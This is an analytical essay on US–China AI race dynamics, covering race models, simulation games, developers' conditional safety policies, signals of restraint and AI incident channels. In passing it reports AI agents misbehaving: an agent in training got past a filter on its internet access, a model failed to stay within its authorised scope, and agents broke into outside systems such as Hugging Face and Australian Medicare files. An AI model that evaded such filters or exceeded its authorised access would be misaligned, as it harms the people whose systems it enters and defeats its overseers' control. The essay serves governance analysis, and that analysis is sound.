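Disclosure can increase or reduce safety in this model. If states learn that they are far apart, the weaker one stops taking risks to catch up and the stronger one can be careful, but if they learn that they are close, they drastically reduce safety to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive. In their simulations with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is safer than private knowledge until m, the measure of decisiveness, reaches about 6, where a lead of 0.2 in the final score wins about 77% of the time.

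They also consider races in which the loser's tests, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. Each state then invests less in safety because it gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. A careful state also becomes less careful when its rival cares less about avoiding disasters.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the harm from secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The United States went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. If Moscow had credibly revealed how few missiles it had, Washington might have built fewer.

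The Space Race has been used as an example of harm from openness. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, showed the Americans that they were close behind, and they launched their own within four months. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s and did not set off a race with its rivals.

These cases fit the theory only loosely. The model is about governments accepting a greater risk of accidents, but in these cases they mostly just built faster. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose the cases as illustrations, so the cases do not show how often disclosure helps.

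Whether AI developers should reveal their progress depends on how decisive a lead in the AI race is. Developers still overtake one another often, which suggests that a small lead is not yet decisive. That could change if AI systems began to design their own successors, and disclosure that calms competitors today could then make them reckless.

### Races in simulation games

Both models assume that competitors calculate perfectly. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what people did in 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams usually represented the United States, China and two technology companies. On each turn, a team chose up to two policy actions and divided its research effort among projects, and could keep its choices secret.

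When all research was public, the companies almost always began to race. They told governments that safety was important but often neglected it themselves until the end of the game. In almost every session, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, even though many players worked in AI or were training to do so.

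In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, but somebody usually broke the agreement. Secrecy did not bring safety either, since teams stole each other's research and were sometimes shocked near the end to find a rival had caught up.

The results resemble the race models, but they are weak evidence about real governments. The three facilitators who drew these lessons had designed the game, and they had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 sessions. They built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments stepped in, and they gave teams conditions for winning. Players also had less at stake than a real chief executive, who may lose the company by deploying a dangerous system, while a player who delays deployment loses only a game. Most players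 were Europeans or Americans, so their portrayal of China shows mainly how Westerners expect China to behave.

### The answers to DeepSeek

DeepSeek signalled its capability to American competitors on 20 January 2025 by releasing R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. Anyone could download it. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day.

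DeepSeek's R1 model was strong evidence of the company's ability, because outsiders could run it themselves. Its cost was much less certain. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of V3, the model it built R1 on, cost about $5.6 million. That figure left out earlier research and experiments, but many people took it for the total cost and so underestimated what a newcomer would have to spend to catch up.

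President Trump called the release of DeepSeek's R1 a wake-up call for American industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised the model, welcomed the competition and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that R1 made controls on chip exports to China more important. Within a few weeks, Alphabet and Amazon announced plans to spend far more on data centres and other equipment in 2025 than in 2024.

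None of them concluded that the race was lost or not worth running. R1 made the American lead look smaller, which under the first model should have made American developers less careful.

It is hard to show that DeepSeek's R1 made American developers move faster or test less. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, but it had said in December that it planned to do so around then. The large technology companies had also been increasing their spending before R1 appeared. Altman's promise of earlier releases is the best evidence of a direct response, but an earlier release does not necessarily mean less testing. Although R1 clearly changed what American leaders said about the race, its effect on developers' safety work is unknown.

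### The gap between open and closed models

R1 was an open model, but the leading American developers keep the weights of their best models private. As a result, the gap in ability between the best open and closed models has become a common measure of how close the followers are.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and SCSP puts it five points below Anthropic's closed model Fable 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a fairly small gap. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra less than two months later, so the five-point figure only describes the gap at the time of Kimi K3's release.

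A comparison of released models also leaves out whatever developers are keeping back. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview in April without putting it on general sale, so a follower that looked only at products would have thought the leaders were closer than they were. A benchmark score for an open model may also overstate its developer's ability. If Moonshot copied answers from Fable 5, as American agencies alleged, K3's score partly reflects Anthropic's work and may not show how well Moonshot could do without a leader to copy.

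Open release also gives the leader more information than the follower. American developers can download K3, test it as thoroughly as they like and learn roughly how close Moonshot is. Moonshot can't test their unreleased models, so it has to guess how far behind it is. Neither race model covers this case exactly. In the first model, with an enmity of 0.5, a leader that saw its advantage fall from 0.4 to 0.2 would cut its safety from 0.8 to 0.4. But nobody knows how to convert five points on an index into a value of Δ, or how much more decisive the next five points might be.

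### "Whoever wins AI, wins"

Leaders also signal what losing would mean. In 2017 Vladimir Putin predicted that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In September 2026 President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy" and wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that hasty regulation would make the United States lose the race to China. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese.

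Anyone can make these statements about who is ahead, whether or not they are true, but the statements may still affect how much each side minds losing. If a Chinese official believes the winner will dominate everyone else, her government's enmity is close to 1. With an American lead of 0.2, a rise in Chinese enmity from 0.25 to 1 would raise the chance of disaster from 20% to 80%.

An American president who says the winner will take everything may mean to encourage American companies. In the model, though, the effect on Beijing matters more while the United States is ahead, because the follower's enmity limits how careful the leader can be. By adding to that enmity, the statement makes the United States' own position more dangerous.

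Amodei said that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies as large as possible so that they have room to slow down. But pursuing a larger lead could also make a rival more afraid of losing, which could offset the benefit. Suppose this policy doubled the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but also persuaded China that losing would be twice as bad, raising its enmity from 0.25 to 0.5. The leader's safety would stay at 0.8 despite the larger lead.

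When the side that is ahead warns about safety, its rival can easily hear a request to stay behind. China's foreign ministry took Amodei's remarks as a threat and replied that "narratives of threat" only disrupted the global governance of AI. President Xi Jinping had warned in June that humans could lose control of AI, but his government rejected calls to slow development. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that Beijing saw those calls as an American attempt to assert technological dominance.

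### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety rules take competitors' actions into account. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

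In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

A clause like OpenAI's could in principle deter a careless competitor, which would know that OpenAI might match its speed. But weaker safeguards at OpenAI would mostly endanger the public rather than the competitor, and a competitor that wanted to win might prefer not to face regulators alone. The threat would be more effective against a competitor that feared a disaster, but such a competitor is less likely to release a dangerous system in the first place.

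The clause does limit how far safeguards can fall. If every developer promised to stay more protective than its least careful competitor, nobody who kept the promise could start a decline. But a single developer without such a rule could start one, and the others could then lower their safeguards to just above its level. An open model might be enough to set this off, since anyone who downloads it can remove its safeguards. A company may also misjudge a competitor's precautions, most of which outsiders cannot see.

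Without the clause, OpenAI might quietly lower its standards under competitive pressure, as both race models predict. The duty to announce a change at least gives regulators and customers a chance to object. The delays OpenAI says it accepted with Astra do not suggest that it wants an excuse to lower its standards.

Anthropic's condition has a different justification. If a careful developer pauses alone, careless ones may win the race. Whether that would make the world less safe depends on how close the other competitors are to each other.

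In the earlier example, the lead is 0.2, enmity is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader binds itself to full safety whatever happens, the follower can win with a safety level just below 0.8, and the chance of disaster drops to about 20%. The leader loses the race, but its expected payoff is 0.4, the same as if it had won with less safety.

If there is also a third team, only 0.05 behind the second, the second and third teams race each other once the leader has committed to full safety. The winner can then maintain a safety level of only 0.05 ÷ 0.5, or 0.1. The chance of disaster is therefore 90%, which is higher than if the leader had made no commitment.

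Anthropic has several strong competitors, so its argument is reasonable. But under its policy, a pause is most likely when the company is well ahead and would lose least by pausing. The policy allows the company to continue in a close race, which is the dangerous case in both models when competitors know each other's strength. Anthropic also has to judge for itself whether its lead is significant, and a company that wants to keep training has a reason to decide that it is not. If its competitors adopted the same rule and all the companies were close together, none would have to pause.

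A policy of this kind therefore permits a race more than it deters one. It could work better as an offer to pause once named competitors had paused and outsiders could check. The next section covers proposals to slow down together.

### Whether talk makes the race

Some researchers doubt that the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet seem determined to build it first, judging by its public statements and actions. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that "US-associated actors" have constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is in such a race.

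American technology companies gain from that story because it supports their case against regulation. Rendall and colleagues compare them with groups in earlier rivalries that exaggerated foreign threats, had inside information and stood to profit from competition. They also point out that AI development lacks the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. Washington, they add, repeatedly relaxed its controls on chip sales to China, which a government fully committed to racing would be unlikely to do.

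Even if they are right, talk of a race could still create one. Chinese leaders who hear that Americans are racing for global dominance may decide they have to race too, which would start the kind of spiral Jervis described.

But the evidence about China is not very strong. A government racing in secret would also avoid saying so, and Chinese developers are competing hard to build better models, whatever they call their goal. The American evidence has also changed since Rendall and colleagues wrote in October, because the November rules considerably tightened restrictions on remote access to chips.

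The main reply is that the stakes would be real even if nobody talked about them. If superintelligence could give one state a decisive strategic advantage, a government that ignored the possibility would be risking its independence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should therefore compete fiercely to stay ahead. A healthy lead, he wrote, would let the country give up some of that lead to get safety right, and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength.

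The first race model supports part of this argument, since a larger Δ lets the leader be more careful. But the model assumes that enmity stays the same as the lead grows. Rendall and colleagues object that China might attack before the United States finished building superintelligence, and that an American monopoly on it could also help a dictator at home. They also doubt that the Trump administration would use a lead to improve safety, since it has shown little concern about whether such a system would have the right goals.

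Both sides could be partly right. AI may well affect the balance of power whatever politicians say, and their language may also make each government expect worse treatment if it loses. In that case, the race would be real and the language would make it more dangerous.

Aschenbrenner's case for racing depends most on the leader choosing to slow down near the end, when it has almost won and a rival may be close behind. In the game sessions that Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed, no team slowed down over imminent safety concerns, although losing would have had no consequences for the players outside the game.

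## How restraint can be shown and incidents explained

Restraint is a decision not to build or use a capability that would threaten a rival's survival. Rivals need more evidence of it than a promise, because a state or developer that intended to break the promise could make it too. For example, Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of an American lead to work on safety would reassure China only if Chinese leaders believed that the Americans would not use the lead to destroy them.

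### Four kinds of costly signal

Costly signals differ in whether the sender bears the cost immediately or later, and in whether its later conduct changes that cost. James Fearon described tying hands and sunk costs in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), and Kai Quek added installment costs and reducible costs in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021). The AI examples in the table come from CSET's brief *Decoding Intentions* (2023).

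| Signal | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Building large testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Keeping account of the chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it can recover some of the cost | Investing in models whose workings people can inspect |

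One act can combine several kinds of cost. In Quek's example, a state that builds a military base in an ally's territory pays a sunk cost for construction and installment costs for upkeep. His example of a reducible cost is a bomb shelter, which is expensive to build but reduces the state's losses if it later goes to war.

Some of the AI examples are weak evidence of restraint because an ambitious state would take the same steps for its own reasons. A government that wanted a reliable AI weapon would also build testing facilities.

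### Whether a hostile state could send the same signal

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. Fearon modelled how a state tries to show that it will fight, and they adapt his models to a state that wants to show restraint.

In their games, State A is either restrained or aggressive, and State B does not know which. A sends a signal, and B then decides whether to start a preventive war. If B does not attack, A gains the decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

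The numbers in this section's examples are invented. Suppose each side loses 30 in a war and peace is worth 0 to both. If A exploits its advantage, B loses 200, while A gains 100 if it is aggressive and nothing if it is restrained.

If B will attack unless A accepts a sunk cost, a restrained A will accept up to 30, the amount it would lose in the war. An aggressive A will accept up to 130, because it avoids the war and gains 100 later. An aggressive state would accept any cost that a restrained one would, so B learns nothing about A's type when A accepts it. Installment costs fail for the same reason. The seller of a bad car can't afford to offer a warranty, but here the dishonest sender is willing to accept a higher cost than the honest one.

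Tying hands can work because A incurs the penalty only if it exploits its advantage. A penalty of 60 would still leave an aggressive A with a gain of 40, but a penalty of 120 would leave it with a loss of 20, so it would hold back. B still could not tell whether A was aggressive, but it would no longer need to know. A reducible cost can have the same effect if A deposits 120 and gets it back only if it doesn't exploit its advantage.

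Patell and Guest find that such signals reveal A's type only in a special case. An aggressive A must prefer an early war to leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because it fears B will catch up. The penalty must also be at least the gain from domination plus the loss from war, a total of 130 in this example.

### Why reputation does not bind a dominant state

The usual penalty for breaking a public promise is a damaged reputation. A president who breaks his word may lose votes, and other governments may stop trusting his country. Patell and Guest doubt that either consequence would restrain a state with a decisive advantage. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. A dominant state might also no longer need other governments' cooperation, so they would have little leverage over it.

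Patell and Guest describe a "power shift problem", in which a signal sent today has to influence a state that will be far more powerful when the time comes to keep its promise. This affects money as well as reputation, because a deposit that looks enormous now might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed. They think the prospect of losing its reputation would still restrain such a country somewhat, since it might prefer being admired to ruling the world by force, but that this would probably not be enough by itself to make it keep its promise.

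The type shift problem is that a restrained government may become aggressive. Voters can replace it, its leaders can change their minds, and the prospect of overwhelming power may corrupt them. In the example, B would lose 30 from war and 200 from domination by A, so it should attack if it sees more than a 15% chance (30 ÷ 200) that A will turn aggressive and exploit its advantage.

Patell and Guest use this calculation to show how a change of type can undo a tying-hands signal. But a penalty of 120 would also stop a newly aggressive government that valued domination at 100, so their argument has to assume either that the new government values domination at more than 120 or that the penalty has lost its force by then.

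### Removing the option to attack

A state could also make the attack impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It could build AI systems that lack the most threatening abilities, or that refuse to use them even when their operator asks. A rival confident in such a guarantee would not need to trust anyone's intentions.

Developers don't yet know how to make a model refuse reliably, and anyone who has the model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. To be reassured, a rival of the United States would have to believe that every advanced system it knew about was safe and that no others existed. Confirming that no others existed might require monitoring computing power across the whole country.

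Even a model guaranteed to be harmless might help to invent a weapon that worked without it, or to build a successor that lacked the guarantee. Preventing it from helping to build such a successor would mean making some of its rules permanent, so its developers could not correct them if they turned out to be mistaken.

Patell and Guest also propose a form of collateral. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them over the internet. If it broke its commitment, the host could seize or destroy them. An aggressive United States might take the chips back by force, but it would have to act against the host and the rival at the same time. Patell and Guest accept that no American government would agree to this today.

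Less drastic measures include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that developers set for their models, and requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike. A 2014 bill on such consultation defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. That definition could miss an AI-enabled attack, which might involve no soldiers and be over within hours. New rules for secret AI weapons could also alarm a rival by suggesting that the United States expected to have them.

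### How much reassurance is enough

Patell and Guest think restraint is much more feasible if the rival is uncertain about what will happen. Suppose the rival sees a 0.8 chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 0.7 chance that the United States will then gain that advantage, and a 0.4 chance that the United States will then use it against the rival. The probability of all three is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.224, which is above the 0.16 at which sabotage became worthwhile in the earlier example.

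If American signals lowered the last figure to 0.25, the product would be 0.14 and the rival would no longer expect to gain from sabotage, even though it would still see a one in four chance that a dominant United States would turn on it. By Bayes' rule, a signal would lower the figure this much if a restrained government were twice as likely as a hostile one to send it.

A rival that was certain the United States would gain the advantage would need much more reassurance, because the last figure would have to fall below 0.16. A capability demonstration can therefore offset diplomatic reassurance. If an impressive new model raised the second figure from 0.7 to 0.9, the product would rise from 0.14 to 0.18, even though the rival's view of American intentions had not changed.

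The promise may not have to last forever, since the rival may expect to catch up. But Washington can't observe these probabilities, and Patell and Guest warn that it might learn too late that its signals had failed. They think regular diplomatic contact would help it judge how rivals were interpreting those signals.

### Developers' signals in 2026

Patell and Guest focus on the US government, but rivals may not distinguish it from American companies. They cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the capabilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing system AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. A developer's restraint could therefore affect how Beijing sees the United States, although no developer can promise how its government will behave.

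The most prominent call for restraint was Amodei's 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to ANI, an Indian news agency, he proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and cooperating globally. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier.

Anthropic's call for a slowdown was close to cheap talk on its own, because a company that wanted only its competitors to slow down could have made the same call. It did constrain Anthropic slightly, since employees and critics can quote it if the company speeds up.

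Anthropic also committed to accepting embedded evaluators whatever other companies did, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Hosting evaluators would be an installment cost, because a company would have to keep giving up staff time and exposing its secrets. Embedded evaluators could also provide much better evidence than an occasional outside review. METR and Redwood Research examined only seven days of agent activity around the Hugging Face attack, whereas an evaluator who stayed for months could see failed tests and unreleased models.

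In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* (2024), the policy researcher Brundage argued that developers struggle to prove they are harmless because the proof may expose trade secrets, private data or security weaknesses. Neutral auditors could confirm a developer's claims without publishing all the evidence. Embedded evaluators could do this if the company could not dismiss them over embarrassing findings or control what they published.

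OpenAI gave up more by pausing work than it would have by making a pledge. In August it stopped some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. In September an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused other training and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

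OpenAI could not recover the weeks it lost, and losing them was a serious setback in a close race. But any company whose agents had broken into other people's systems would have had good commercial and legal reasons to stop and repair those agents. The pauses are therefore some evidence that OpenAI takes accidents seriously, but almost none about how it, or Washington, would use a model that worked properly.

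Restraint is hard to check. Outsiders can see whether a model is on sale, but not whether a training run has stopped. A suspicious government might even think a developer was hiding a model it had shelved, much as Claudia Plattner suspected when Chinese companies stopped updating their open models.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. A company that broke it would mainly risk embarrassment. The accord may matter more to the signatories than to China, because a developer whose safety rules depend on what its rivals do now has slightly more reason to expect those rivals to accept an auditor.

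All these signals concern how carefully companies build AI, not whether the United States would use it to destroy a rival. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, came closer to addressing this on 1 December, when he denied that Washington was "pursuing the strangulation of China" or regime change. He also insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region, according to the Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). An official planning to overthrow China's government would have issued the same denial, but Patell and Guest think such statements can still shift a rival's beliefs a little if officials keep repeating them.

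### How Washington and Beijing read the call to slow down

The American and Chinese governments each suspected that slowing down would help the other. After the warnings in September, Trump wrote that "the only one that is happy about it is China", according to CBS News. China's government saw the call to slow down as an American attempt to stay ahead.

Both suspicions arise because each government would know whether its own developers had slowed down but would have to guess about the other's. Each could therefore expect to be the one that lost ground. Amodei also made Beijing's suspicion easier to hold by presenting a larger lead for democracies as a way to gain time for safety.

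CSET argues that commitments are more credible when public and private leaders send compatible messages. In September, Beijing heard conflicting messages from the United States, with executives asking for a slower pace while the president promised to win.

Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told CBS News that a coordinated slowdown might be the wrong way to engage China. She suggested easier steps, such as sharing cybersecurity practices, preventing terrorists from misusing AI, and holding low-level technical talks. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed that each country reduce the risks of its own AI for its own security, whatever the other did. His approach requires no trust, but it would do little to signal restraint because each country would be acting in its own interest.

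Trump sounded more open to regulation after meeting Xi Jinping in November. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He ruled out any regulations that would destroy trillions of dollars of value, and repeated that whoever won the race would win.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

The two governments agreed on something much smaller than a slowdown. China announced in May that they would hold a dialogue on AI, but the White House did not confirm this at the time. In September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. China's commerce ministry said the two sides held their first dialogue on AI during that month's trade consultations, according to Global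 Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

After Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, with the next exchange due by November. It also announced a communication channel for AI incidents. China confirmed both plans, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

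By 11 November, Bessent was saying that the United States and China had established the dialogue but were still setting up the channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release. It is unclear whether the session due by November took place.

### What confidence-building measures can do

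In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) treats the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that help rivals communicate and understand each other's actions, making accidental escalation less likely. She distinguishes them from arms control because they include no verification or enforcement. They would not slow either country's AI development or change the balance of power.

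A channel can still make an explanation more believable, because the timing of a message can be informative even if the words are not. Suppose half of the American AI agents that enter Chinese government networks are there by accident and the other half are spying. In 60% of accidents, Washington warns Beijing before the Chinese find the agent. It does so in only 5% of spying cases, because the warning would give up its access.

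An early warning from Washington would lower the probability the Chinese assign to spying from 50% to about 8%. If they found the agent first, Washington's silence would instead raise it to about 70%. An explanation at that point would hardly help, because a government caught spying would also claim an accident. If 90% of governments that had an accident and 80% of those caught spying gave that explanation, the probability would fall only to 68%.

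But Washington can warn Beijing only about incidents it knows about. Australia learned only about three months later that an OpenAI agent had opened its Medicare files, and a similar delay would make an American accident look like espionage to China. For a channel to be useful, developers would need to detect stray agents quickly, tell their own government, and keep records that could support the explanation, as OpenAI's credentials did after the attack on Hugging Face.

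Governments can also use a channel to ask questions. American officers could have asked Beijing about the cargo of the Chinese ship they nearly boarded. A denial would have proved little, since China could have issued one whatever the ship carried, but it could have offered an inspection, as it did with the Yinhe in 1993.

These channels help only if the other side answers. China suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but rarely used it afterwards, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. An AI channel could fail in the same way, because a government may cut contact to show anger just when an accident most needs explaining.

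### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he presented the agreement as separate from the competition for AI supremacy, which would continue.

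VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Rediff (2026) notes that the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had called on both countries to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese account may describe the same understanding more generally, or Bessent may have made it sound more specific than it was.

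The leaders had some precedent from 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more military activity but is harder to apply. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

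Without answers to these questions, the understanding is close to cheap talk. It would not have prevented the near-boarding of the Chinese ship, because people were already making the decisions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits, commanders might come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war. They could then easily satisfy a requirement for human approval without using much judgment.

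### Military crisis talks

The two militaries have more practice talking to each other, mostly about ships and aircraft. Their officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November under an agreement on maritime safety. According to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026), they reviewed how both sides had applied their rules for encounters at sea and in the air. A separate working group on crisis communication met for the fourth time in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times (2026).

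In September the militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). It was still unfinished in November. Kommersant's *SCMP*, a summary of a South China Morning Post report, attributes the delay to disagreement among the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department about how much it should cover. The summary adds that the existing arrangements suit accidents such as collisions but are inadequate for a major crisis over Taiwan or nuclear weapons.

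| Arrangement | Latest reported position |
|---|---|
| Maritime safety talks | Operating, with meetings in May and November |
| Crisis communication working group | Operating, with a fourth meeting in November |
| AI dialogue | First held in September, next exchange due by November |
| AI incident channel | Agreed in September, still being set up in November |
| Military crisis memorandum | Agreed in September, unfinished in November |
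| Human involvement in military AI decisions | Announced by Bessent in November, with no published text |

Only the military arrangements clearly operate, and their officers have specific incidents to discuss. When two warships come too close, both sides can compare what happened with written rules. The two governments have not published even a list of the AI incidents they would report. They could start with cases both would recognise, such as an AI agent entering the other's government networks or interfering with a power station, and agree how soon the responsible side should call.

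Trump and Xi were due to meet again within days of Colby's remarks and could finish the memorandum then. Signing it would not show that the AI channel worked, but the two governments could test the channel with an exercise in which one reported an invented accident and the other tried to check the explanation.
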